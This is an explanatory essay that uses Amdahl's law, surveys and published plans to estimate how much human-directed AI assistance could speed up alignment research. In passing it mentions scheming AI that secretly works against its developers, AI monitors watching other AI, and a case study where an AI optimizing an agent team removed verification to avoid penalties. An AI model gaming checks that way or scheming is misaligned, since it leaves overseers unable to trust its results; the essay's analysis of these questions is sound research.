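# How far human-directed AI assistance can speed up alignment research: estimates from bottlenecks

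## How slow steps limit the speed of a whole process

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. "Alignment" has many definitions, some of which conflict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting on AI safety, gives a common one, in which an AI's goals, values and behaviours are consistent with what its creators or operators intended. Scientists still know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice much of the research aims more narrowly at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The work includes both theory and experiments on models. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates empirical alignment research, which people can check roughly as they check any normal science, from conceptual alignment research, where experiments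 and proofs give little help and people have to rely on "just thinking about it".

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers now use AI to automate major parts of safety and oversight inside their companies. How much faster alignment research can go depends on which tasks people keep for themselves. If AI writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper, but people still choose the problem and decide what the results mean, the project can't be shorter than the time people spend on those two steps. Estimates of the overall speedup depend mostly on how long that is.

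### Who makes the judgments

Execution steps are coding, running experiments, processing data, searching the literature and drafting. Judgment steps are choosing and framing problems, interpreting results, evaluating work and deciding what to do next. In human-directed assistance, AI does the work people give it, and people do the judgment steps. In automated alignment research, AI systems do the judgment steps too, and people at most approve the outcome.

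Real projects can sit somewhere between the two. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how a research program might move gradually from one to the other. Early on, AI agents improve models against alignment metrics, build test environments and watch other models for bad behaviour. Humans set the targets and directions and judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that the next model is safe. Later, agents invent new metrics and lines of research, and increasingly assemble the safety assessment themselves. By then, the human researchers resemble a funding body that reads the results of its grants.

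The forum post *Cyborgism* is an early plan for human-directed assistance that rejects autonomous agents and proposes tools that extend a researcher's thinking. One such tool is Loom, an interface in which a language model writes many continuations of a text as a branching tree and the researcher prunes the branches. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows what autonomous agents could do by August 2026. Agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 devised and tested training fixes for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best fixes significantly reduced the failures they targeted and carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human-written ideas to start from did not improve their results.

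So people can apparently hand off at least one judgment step, the choice of approach, when the problem is well defined, although someone had already picked out and characterized the ten failures. Human direction still made a difference on a more open-ended task. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to create benchmarks hard enough to challenge AI systems. Without human direction, the agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. The model scored 83.1 when a human named the subject in one sentence (judging whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the criticism), and 65.9 when a human provided a detailed specification and hand-picked sources. This evidence is thin. The result without human direction comes from a single run, and on a second subject the detailed specification only lowered the score from 90.7 to 84.4. Benchmark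 creation is also general AI research rather than alignment research. Still, the results fit Africa's view in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Africa thought in March 2026 that this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

People can stay involved in research without slowing it down. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which AI does research at the level of top human experts while humans evaluate the output as it appears and step in only when they see a problem, so the research never waits for them. The limit described next applies when research does have to wait for people.

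### Adding up the hours

Let T be the time a project took without AI. A fraction h of that time, the human share, went to judgment steps. The rest, 1 − h, went to execution steps. Now suppose AI makes execution s times faster and leaves judgment as it was. The judgment steps still take hT hours, and the execution steps take (1 − h)T/s hours. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new time, and T cancels out:

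S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, (1 − h)/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/h. This ceiling is the speedup a project would have if execution took no time. Better coding agents cannot raise it, because they do not reduce the judgment hours.

The formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was responding to enthusiasm for machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went to "data management housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but very probably could not cut it to a third. He put the resulting limit at five to seven times the sequential rate, which is about what the formula gives for sequential shares of 20% and 13%. The paper contains no equations, but Amdahl concluded that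 effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI. AI agents take the place of the processors, routine subtasks are the parallel work, and decisions an agent cannot predict from what it already knows are the sequential part. The usual reason for treating human judgment as sequential is that people can run many computations at once but have to judge one thing at a time. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives this reason in a passage it describes as speculative.

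Applying the law to research assumes that a project is a fixed list of steps, done one after another, each taking a fixed amount of work. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists the fixed split between serial and parallel work among the premises that modern computers no longer meet, and research fits the assumptions even less well. Liang points out that in exploratory work people discover what they want as they work. The line between judgment and execution is also blurred, as Bowkis and colleagues show with automated red teaming (using AI to provoke a model into misbehaving). Someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did, even though the task looks like pure execution. Recording all of this time as execution would therefore understate h.

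### A project of 1,000 hours

Consider an invented project in which researchers test whether a new training method makes a chatbot less prone to flatter its users. Without AI, the project takes them 1,000 hours. They spend 100 hours choosing and framing the problem, which includes settling what counts as flattery. They spend another 100 hours interpreting the results, including whether the model stopped flattering people or learned to recognize the test. They spend a further 100 hours evaluating the work and deciding what to do next. The remaining 700 hours are execution. The first three tasks total 300 hours, so the human share h is 0.3.

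With execution ten times faster, the 700 hours become 70 and the project takes 370 hours, a speedup of 2.7. With instant execution it takes 300 hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 3.3. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in speed. Doubling the speed of execution saves 350 hours, while going from 10 times faster to 100 times faster saves only 63 more. Judgment also takes up a larger share of the researchers' time, rising from 30% of the project to 81% when execution is ten times faster.

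Other human shares give very different results:

| Human share (h) | Speedup if execution is 10 times faster | Speedup if execution is 30 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 20 |

If human judgment takes half the time, raising AI's execution speedup from 10 to 30 times barely changes the overall speedup, but if judgment takes a twentieth of the time, the same improvement nearly doubles it. Disagreement about how good coding agents will become therefore matters mostly if the human share is small. How much of the time in real alignment research goes to judgment is an empirical question.

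### What a tenfold speedup requires

The formula also runs backwards. Fix the speedup S that a plan calls for and solve for the largest human share that allows it:

h = (s − S) / (S(s − 1))

For S = 10, the largest possible human share approaches 0.1 as s grows without limit, and reaches 0.1 only if execution is instant. The largest share is zero when s = 10 and 20/290, or about 0.07, when s = 30. At s = 30, a 1,000-hour project could include 69 hours of judgment and 931 of execution. AI would cut the 931 hours to about 31, for a total of about 100.

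Making the 1,000-hour flattery project ten times faster would mean saving 900 hours. Execution took only 700, so the other 200 would have to come from the judgment steps. Faster execution alone could achieve smaller speedups. A twofold speedup needs execution to be 3.5 times faster, and a threefold speedup needs it to be 21 times faster.

The same arithmetic applies to chip design. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, considers a design change in which writing the candidate design takes a fifth of the time, and checking and review take the rest. If AI writes the design 20 times faster, a change that took 100 units of time takes 81, a speedup of 1.235. Even an infinitely fast design tool would only raise the speedup to 1.25. The example, published in November 2026, is hypothetical, and the one-fifth share had not been measured in real hardware projects. It shows why one tool's speedup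 is a poor estimate of the whole project's speedup. Wang does not take it as an argument against large productivity gains in general, because AI may also speed up specification, debugging or verification, which would make the accelerated fraction larger than a fifth.

### Where the assumptions can fail

That last possibility applies to research too: judgment may get faster. An AI system that summarizes results or criticizes a plan could shorten the steps that people still perform. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives a general form of Amdahl's law in which every part of a process has its own speedup. With j for the speedup of judgment, it becomes

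S = 1 / (h/j + (1 − h)/s)

and the ceiling rises from 1/h to j/h. Everything then depends on how large j can get while people are still the ones judging.

Using AI also adds work that was not in the original 1,000 hours, which reduces the time saved. People have to tell the AI what they want, check its output and correct it. In Liang's model, this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the hours needed per unit of work, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. He makes an exception for output that a machine can verify, such as code with tests or mathematics with proofs. Conceptual alignment research rarely has tests or proofs that a machine could check.

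Abundant work may also replace scarce work. A researcher with a limited budget thinks hard about which of twenty experiments to run, but if running them took almost no money or effort, the researcher might run all twenty and skip some of the thinking. Amdahl's formula doesn't account for this because it holds the amount of each kind of work fixed. In *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum exchange about AI research, one participant grants that the reverse can happen, with superhuman skill at choosing experiments partly making up for slow coding and slow runs, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold up the whole process. How far such trades can go depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another.

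Finally, Wang notes that real workflows are not serial, and that their length depends on the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another and on when people are available. Overlapping two steps can shorten a project even if the total work stays the same. A faster tool saves no time if its output would have been ready before a scheduled review anyway. A researcher who works on a second project while AI executes the first may finish more research in a year, though neither project gets shorter.

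## What a tenfold speedup means and which plans assume one

A lab that claims AI has made its researchers ten times as productive may mean that their projects finish in a tenth of the time, or only that AI writes 90% of their code. Several plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI to speed up alignment research, often without specifying which kind of speedup they need.

### Four measures of uplift

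Anthropic appeared to claim, in the system card (a safety report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, that AI had made its technical staff four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at the nonprofit Redwood Research, doubted this in April 2026, and his own guess was about 1.55. He also complained that nobody outside the company could tell what "productive" meant. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes four measures:

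- Serial labour acceleration is the X at which a company would be equally happy to give up AI and have all its staff work X times faster. Everything speeds up, including thinking and meetings.
- Parallel labour acceleration is the X at which the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have X times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and knowledge.
- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
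- The fraction of work done by AI is a share, such as the share of lines of code that AI wrote.

The first measure is the most demanding. Staff who work ten times faster would finish the 1,000-hour flattery project in 100 hours, because the 300 hours of judgment would shrink to 30 and the 700 hours of execution to 70. A team ten times as large could also finish the execution in 70 hours by splitting it up, but it couldn't settle what counts as flattery in a tenth of the time. If the team can't divide any of the judgment, the project takes 370 hours, a speedup of 2.7. Greenblatt also considers a parallel acceleration much less useful than a serial acceleration of the same size.

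### Why 90% of the work is not a tenfold speedup

Suppose AI makes execution instant, and the researchers respond by asking for a lot more of it. They test their training method on a dozen extra chatbots and have the AI chart everything. These extras would have taken 2,000 hours by hand, and we assume for simplicity that they require no further judgment. AI has done 2,700 hours' worth of work and the researchers have done 300, so AI's share is 90%. Doing all of it without AI would take 3,000 hours instead of 300, so the current work acceleration is 10.

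But without AI, the researchers would have skipped the extras and answered their question in 1,000 hours, so AI got them the answer 3.3 times sooner. If the extras made the answer better, AI was worth more than that. It was worth a factor of ten only if the extras were worth the 2,000 hours they would have taken by hand. Greenblatt raises this problem when he suggests that companies correct their uplift estimates for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick.

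The example also shows how AI can do 90% of the work while the human share h is still 0.3. This is possible because h is a share of the original project's hours, while the 90% is a share of a larger total that includes work added because AI was available.

### From faster labour to faster progress

Even a real tenfold serial acceleration may not make research progress ten times faster, because experiments also need computing power. For AI research and development, Greenblatt uses a rough formula:

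progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. Progress speeds up tenfold if both grow tenfold, but only by a factor of about 3.5 if labour alone does. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would put the gain from labour alone between 2 and 5. At his preferred exponent, labour would have to accelerate about 66-fold to speed up progress tenfold on its own, and he trusts the formula only up to about thirtyfold.

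These are guesses about AI development in general. Alignment theory that uses no experiments would not be slowed by a shortage of computing power, while a project that trains large models could be slowed more than the formula suggests. Still, making staff effectively ten times faster is not enough for a plan that needs ten years of progress in one year, unless the plan also has ten times the computing power.

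### Plans for an automated researcher

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 first building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use). This would be an AI that can do alignment research, so that people don't have to work out by themselves how to align much more capable systems.

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a very large scale. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems. The deadline covered the whole effort, and OpenAI did not specify a speedup. Both leaders left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

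Leike was still optimistic in 2026. He expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people evaluate the important results. A critic objected that every part of a project requires judgment, down to how to structure the code and what to plot, so people can't isolate the judgment and check it. Leike replied that most of these small decisions arguably don't matter much. But he considered "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, one of the approach's weakest points, and he thought the field had made little progress on them. If he is right about the small decisions, people could leave a lot of judgment to AI without much loss, and their share of the work would be smaller than the number of decisions suggests.

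Carlsmith uses Leike's term for AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He expects people with such an AI to do at least as well as they would have done alone, "but much faster", and doesn't give a figure. Such an AI would automate the research, so the speedup is limited to 1/h only if the research has to wait for human supervisors.

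Carlsmith compares safety work with AI development instead of giving a number. He worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the creation of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans. The speedup that safety work needs then depends on how fast capabilities are advancing and how much safety work there is to do. If the problem needs little work, people might manage without much acceleration, but he doesn't want to count on that.

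His plan also has an earlier stage, in which people direct the work of building the alignment MVP with help from weaker AI systems. The limits on human-directed assistance therefore affect how soon the MVP is built, even though they may not apply to it afterwards.

### Hobbhahn's tenfold and hundredfold speedups

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, assumes that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory by 2027 and that the laboratory will accept a delay of no more than three months. Hobbhahn also warns that at some point an AI will speed up research significantly ("e.g. 10x"), and expects a bad outcome if that AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers, and they can neither detect nor stop it.

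Hobbhahn hopes for a much larger speedup in safety research. He imagines that the model "would compress 100 years of human AI safety research into less than a year", which is more than a hundredfold speedup. The tenfold figure applies to "any kind of research", and he doesn't say whether it measures labour or results. The hundredfold figure measures a whole field's progress in calendar time. He calls the post low-effort and offers both numbers as illustrations rather than estimates of what AI will achieve.

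People could not direct research a hundred times faster in the way they do now. Even if execution took no time, judgment could take at most 10 hours of a 1,000-hour project, and the flattery project needs 300. Hobbhahn's timeline has 10,000 to a million automated researchers at AI companies by 2028, which suggests that AI would make most of the judgments too.

Hobbhahn's later post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), gives people more to do. He imagines many thousands of copies of AI systems, each about as productive per unit of time as a top researcher, and says only that this parallel labour would "drastically" speed up safety work. Human researchers would define projects clearly enough to hand them over, then evaluate the results. Hobbhahn expects both of these judgment steps to be hard, with thousands of proposals to compare and little time to understand each one.

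His remedy is to do some of the judgment in advance. Researchers could write up a large stock of well-defined projects now and develop measures of success that are hard to game. This would move some hours of judgment out of the period when time is shortest, though it would not reduce the total. If the flattery researchers had finished their 100 hours of framing beforehand, only 200 hours of judgment would remain, and their maximum speedup during the critical period would rise from 3.3-fold to fivefold. This helps only to the extent that people can foresee which questions will matter.

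### Six to twelve months

Some researchers and forecasters think that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports this view but disputes it, arguing that institutions limit the research more than AI capability does. Hobbhahn gives a wider range, finding it plausible that a period of 3 months to 3 years will largely determine how AI turns out.

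The speedup depends on the length of the period and on how long the same work would take people without AI, which nobody knows. The table shows what different estimates of that time would require. The last column assumes that execution takes no time and that people still make all the judgments.

| Time the work would take without AI | Speedup needed to do it in 12 months | Speedup needed to do it in 6 months | Most judgment a 1,000-hour project could contain |
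|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 6 | 333 hours (12 months) or 167 hours (6 months) |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 100 or 50 hours |
| 30 years | 30 | 60 | 33 or 17 hours |
| 100 years | 100 | 200 | 10 or 5 hours |

A decade of progress in one year is therefore a tenfold speedup, and a decade in six months is a twentyfold speedup. If all alignment research were like the flattery project, three years of work would just fit into 12 months, and a decade of work would take three years.

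"Most alignment work" could also mean less than a decade of progress. Suppose the field has done five years' worth of work when the period begins, and little remains when it ends. Slightly more than five further years' worth would then be most of the total. Doing that much would require a speedup of about 5 over a year or 10 over six months.

These figures are averages, and research is unlikely to reach full speed on the first day. If it ran only 3.3 times faster for the first half of a 12-month period, it would have to run almost 17 times faster in the second half to complete a decade of work. The figures are also based on a constant number of researchers. Hiring could make up part of the difference, but new people need time to learn the field, and a six-month period leaves little time for that.

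### Plans that buy time

More time reduces the speedup that a plan needs. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they require and how much lead time they provide for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. What separates the plans is time and political will, and none of them is built around a particular speedup. But lead times can be converted into amounts of work:

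| Plan | Lead time | Work done in that time at a speedup of 3.3 | Speedup needed for a decade of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 33 years | 1 |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 3.3 to 10 years | 3.3 to 10 |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 7 months to 2.5 years | 13 to 60 |

Whether human-directed assistance is fast enough depends heavily on the plan. It could deliver a decade of work under Plan A without any speedup, and under the longest version of Plan B with a human share of 0.3. Under Plan C, even a tenfold speedup would deliver less than a decade of work.

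Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since drafted a more detailed roadmap for Plan C, which they describe as rough notes. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), a summary by another writer, a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months keeps scaling up its AI until the systems could take over AI development and safety research. It then pauses, spends most of its lead on safety, and hands control of further development to the AI. The roadmap uses a threefold acceleration of labour in AI research and development to mark the point where AI starts to become both dangerous and very useful, not as a target for safety research.

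People direct the work until the handoff, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect this to limit its speed. They think smarter AI would not produce more usable research at that stage, because the company would have to hold it back until people understood the results well enough to know they were correct. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law, and it is one reason they recommend a pause at that level of capability. They also think companies will tend to hand the work over to AI too late, out of a misplaced wish to keep people involved.

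The Plan A published in July 2026 is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Alexander), included a tenfold multiplier for AI development rather than for alignment research.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

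Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains its research stage in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both countries stop at AI on the level of top geniuses in the mid-2030s and use it to work on alignment for about ten years, although in the scenario itself they trust the AI by around 2040. Other AI systems watch everything it does and refer anything suspicious to people. Once people can trust it to do honest alignment work, they put "tens of billions of researcher-years" into the problem.

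Ten billion researcher-years is an amount of labour and doesn't translate into a speedup. It would take an imagined field of 1,000 people ten million years, so doing it in a decade would increase labour a millionfold, but Alexander doesn't claim that understanding would advance a million times faster. AI would also do most of the research itself, with people as guards and supervisors, so the figure is of little use for estimating the speedup from human-directed assistance.

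The plan relies more on allowing enough time than on speeding up research. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo says alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. If alignment is still unsolved when the decade ends, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo doesn't expect the world to solve it in time.

### Cyborgism and Amdahl's law

Nicholas Kees and Janus published *Cyborgism* in 2023, when AI was much less capable of working alone. Their plan keeps people directing the work and aims for alignment research to speed up more than AI development does. It doesn't depend on a tenfold speedup or one of any other particular size.

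One commenter cited Amdahl's law as an objection to the plan. Another reader asked whether the human was the part that couldn't be sped up. The commenter agreed, and would be "very surprised if it even improves research rates by 50%". The other reader agreed that autonomous AI would eventually do better, but thought it was still an open question how far human-directed AI could go.

The commenter gave no figure for the human share. For the speedup to be capped at 1.5 times, human judgment would have to take two thirds of the original time, or 667 hours of a 1,000-hour project. With weak tools, the speedup could be just as small even if judgment took much less time. At a human share of 0.3, a 50% gain requires execution to become 1.9 times faster, so anyone who doubted that the models of early 2023 could do this could doubt the gain without appealing to Amdahl's law. The objection is harder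 to sustain with better tools. If AI makes execution ten times faster, the gain stays below 50% only when judgment takes more than 63% of the original time.

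## How much of alignment research is human judgment

The flattery project's human share of 0.3 is based on invented hours. Searches turned up no measurement of the human share in real alignment research. The available evidence comes from surveys in neighbouring fields, a detailed estimate for biomedicine, and one interpretability researcher's account of his own project.

### What counts as judgment time

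The human share is the hours people spent on judgment steps (J) divided by all the hours they worked on the project without AI (T). These hours include everyone's work but not time when only the computers were working.

Calendar time is a poor guide to J and T because much of a project is spent waiting. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. Records of hours worked are better, but they rarely show what kind of work was done. Nykiel, in *A PhD, in Data (Part 1)*, tracked the hours spent on each manuscript during a PhD but had to guess the ratio of writing to research (about one to three).

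Time counted as coding can include judgment, as it does in automated red teaming. Suppose the flattery researchers spent 100 of their 700 execution hours on questions that came up while they were coding, such as what to do when an answer counts as flattery under one definition but not another. Then h is 0.4 rather than 0.3, and the ceiling falls from 3.3 to 2.5. If instead 100 of the 300 judgment hours went to making charts and sorting transcripts, which is execution, h is 0.2 and the ceiling is 5.

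So people who agree about what the researchers did could still plausibly disagree about how to label a tenth of the hours, in either direction, and that would put the ceiling anywhere between 2.5 and 5.

### What time-use surveys show

The closest thing to a measurement in computer science is a survey of 31 PhD students at one US university who work on systems research, meaning networks, databases and other computing infrastructure. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students spent 21.5% of their time on algorithm design and 20.1% on evaluation. They spent the other 58.4% on formulating the problem, building a framework for evaluating solutions, and writing the paper. These figures are the students' own estimates, and a follow-up paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the survey as a small pilot.

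Cheng and colleagues study tools that generate candidate algorithms, test them automatically and refine the best. The tools automate algorithm design and evaluation but don't affect the other three stages. Even if the two automated stages took no time at all, the other three, which take up 58.4% of the time, would limit the speedup to 1.7 times. Speedups on suitable problems can come close to that limit, since no run in the follow-up's ten case studies took more than eight hours or cost more than $30.

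However, 0.584 is not the human share. Building a simulator is largely coding, and much of the paper is drafting, so a general coding agent could shorten both. Algorithm design looks like the creative part, but AI can take it over in systems research because a simulator can easily score every candidate. A lot of alignment research has no such scorer.

Even with a scorer, people have to interpret the scores. In one of the case studies, AI redesigned a team of software-writing agents and was penalized for failures in verification, among other things. In one version, the AI removed verification. The agents' success rate on programming tasks was 30%, compared with 53% for an earlier version that had kept it. The hours someone spends spotting this belong in J, though people would probably log them as evaluation.

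Surveys of people who apply machine learning are older and only partly relevant, but they break the work down further. Munson's *Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps* surveyed 57 practitioners in 2010 and early 2011. Each estimated how the time on one project was divided, counting collaborators' effort but not computer time, which is also how h is defined here. The median shares were 20% for collecting data, 20% for preparing it, 14% for building the model, and 10% each for changing how the data were represented, evaluating the model's performance and studying the finished model.

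Evaluating and studying the model are the steps closest to interpretation, and together they take about 20% of the time. Munson has no separate category for framing the problem, which is part of model building, and respondents complained that project planning was missing. In a Rexer Analytics survey of 265 data miners, which Munson reprints, understanding the business problem took 20% of the time. Adding the two figures gives a human share of about 0.4 and a speedup ceiling of 2.5. This estimate is crude, because the figures come from different groups of people and the first is a sum of two medians, but it's about as close as published data get to a value of h for any kind of machine-learning work.

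A much larger survey gives a lower figure for interpretation. Business Over Broadway's *How do Data Professionals Spend their Time on Data Science Projects?* (2019) reports that more than 23,000 respondents to a survey by Kaggle, a data-science platform, spent about 40% of their project time gathering and cleaning data, 20% building and selecting models, and 11% finding insights and communicating them. It also reports that data analysts spent about 27% of their time cleaning data and research scientists about 20%. None of the respondents were doing alignment research, and a project that tests an existing chatbot may have little data to clean, in which case judgment would make up a larger share of the work.

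Averages also hide how much projects differ. In Munson's survey, only four of the 57 projects spread their time at all evenly, with the longest and shortest steps within 15 percentage points of each other. Some respondents objected to the question because modelling is iterative, which makes it hard to say how long each step took.

A field's maximum speedup depends on the share of its total hours that goes to human judgment, so averaging the ceilings of individual projects can overstate it. Suppose two projects take 1,000 hours each, with 100 hours of judgment in one and 500 in the other. If all other work were instant, the first project would be 10 times faster and the second 2 times faster, for an average of 6. But the two together would take 600 hours instead of 2,000, a speedup of 3.3, because the second project accounts for 500 of the remaining 600 hours.

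Searches found no breakdown of how alignment researchers spend their working time. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* covers a survey that began in March 2022 and asked what tools might help alignment researchers, which is a different question.

### A task-by-task estimate for biomedicine

The most complete estimate of how AI could affect each part of a research project comes from biomedicine. Hebenstreit and colleagues split a project into nine tasks: synthesizing existing knowledge, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval, carrying out experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, preparing the manuscript and publishing it. They class carrying out experiments as physical and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

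Hebenstreit and colleagues then collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications, in a literature search that ran to March 2025. Most of the figures were either below 3 or very high (above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones). They used the low group to set a speedup of 2 for all tasks with the AI of the time, and the high group to set speedups of 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical tasks in a scenario with much more advanced AI. The low figure is now dated, and the high ones are speculative because they assume that results from narrow tasks will hold across whole projects. For example, one system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, a job that human editors say takes them 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that such figures often come from optimized conditions or small parts of a job.

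Their worked example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of physical work and 3 months of waiting for biological processes that nobody can speed up. Doubling the speed of everything except the waiting cuts the project to 19.5 months, which is 1.8 times faster. The advanced AI makes the project ten times faster, cutting it to 3.6 months, 3 of which are waiting.

Human-directed research cannot reach this tenfold speedup, because the speedup depends on AI generating hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting results a hundred times faster than people do, with little or no supervision. If people instead kept 8 of the 24 cognitive months for themselves as judgment and worked at their old pace, the project would take 11.5 months, a speedup of 3.1. Keeping even one month of judgment would lower the speedup from 10 to 7.8. The 8 months and the 1 month are only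 illustrations, because Hebenstreit and colleagues do not divide cognitive work into judgment and execution.

Eight senior biomedical researchers compared the estimates with projects they had led, which had taken 72 months on average, with 73% of the time going to cognitive tasks. They were sceptical about the parts of research that need the most thought. All seven who answered thought a hundredfold speedup of experiment design was an overestimate, and seven of the eight thought the same about hypothesis generation. Seven of eight also rejected the 25-fold figure for carrying out experiments. They were more open to large speedups in paperwork. Four of seven found the estimate plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight found it plausible for preparing manuscripts.

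Most of the eight respondents nevertheless rated human strategic direction as a minor or insignificant limit on acceleration. All eight thought the speed at which the scientific community could assimilate the new tools was a more serious obstacle. But the questionnaire had asked them to imagine AI that makes decisions autonomously, and human direction isn't much of a constraint if AI is already setting much of the direction. Their answers therefore provide little evidence about how much of a biomedical project is human judgment when people still direct it, and eight respondents would be a small sample anyway.

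### From toy models to real ones

Dan Braun works on parameter decomposition, an interpretability method that tries to break a neural network's parameters into simpler parts that people can understand. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, he says he used to think that twofold to threefold speedups were plausible in safety research, but that a tenfold speedup would require AI so capable that it might well take over. He changed his mind after looking at how his team spent its time.

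Most of the work was a repeated cycle. The team tested its current method on toy models (very small networks built for experiments) by running sweeps, in which they trained the same model many times with different settings. They studied the metrics and charts and tried to work out what was going wrong. Then they either ran more sweeps or designed a change to the training process, such as a new loss function (the formula that measures a model's error during training).

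One large sweep at the start would not have saved them the trouble. They had more than 20 possible loss functions and other training details to compare, and they wanted to know how the settings affected one another as well as which combination scored best. A sweep covering all this would have taken a long time to run and produced more output than people could easily take in.

Braun thought that 6 to 12 months of work on better tools, without better underlying AI models, could make this research 3 to 5 times faster than it had been a year earlier. Each agent in a large fleet would go through the loop a few times, and people would review a selection of the results and send the agents in promising directions. He expected most of the gain to come from running sweeps, reading the output and running more sweeps, because the metrics were concrete enough that this often needed little thought. Designing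 good changes to the training process was still too hard for the models, though a list of their suggestions might give a researcher an idea. A tenfold speedup, which Braun didn't think was far off, would require agents to go through the loop more times without getting off track and to bring people better ideas and analysis.

In an update two months later, he stood by 3 to 5 for his earlier work. But by then the team had switched from toy models to real ones, and for the new work he expected only 1.5 to 2 from the same improvement in tools. He thought he had generalized too far from the previous 6 to 12 months.

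Three parts of the work had grown:

- Choosing what to try took more thought. The team had been implementing several small variants and testing them all, and now had to "think deeply about which variants make the most sense".
- Running the experiments took longer. Sweeps had taken less than an hour, while the new jobs took more than three.
- Evaluating the results was harder, because the metrics had become murkier.

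Choosing and evaluating are judgment steps. The longer runs are computer time, so they don't add to h, but people still have to wait for them. Braun says the longer runs and the less clear evaluations both slowed the loop down.

His estimates put an upper limit on the human share, h. A speedup can't exceed 1/h, so if tools could really have made the toy-model work 3 to 5 times faster, h was at most 0.2 to 0.33. For the real-model work, a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times allows an h of up to 0.5 to 0.67. The actual shares could be lower in both cases, because the tools would not have made execution instant. The formula also can't separate extra thinking from longer runs. But within a couple of months, the same people on the same line of research went from work that AI could speed up a lot to work that it could speed up much less. A survey of this team would have produced quite different answers depending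 on when it was done.

All of this is one researcher's guess about tools that did not exist yet. Braun thought his work was more conceptual than most safety research, so he expected larger speedups in other safety work, though he wrote that before the update.

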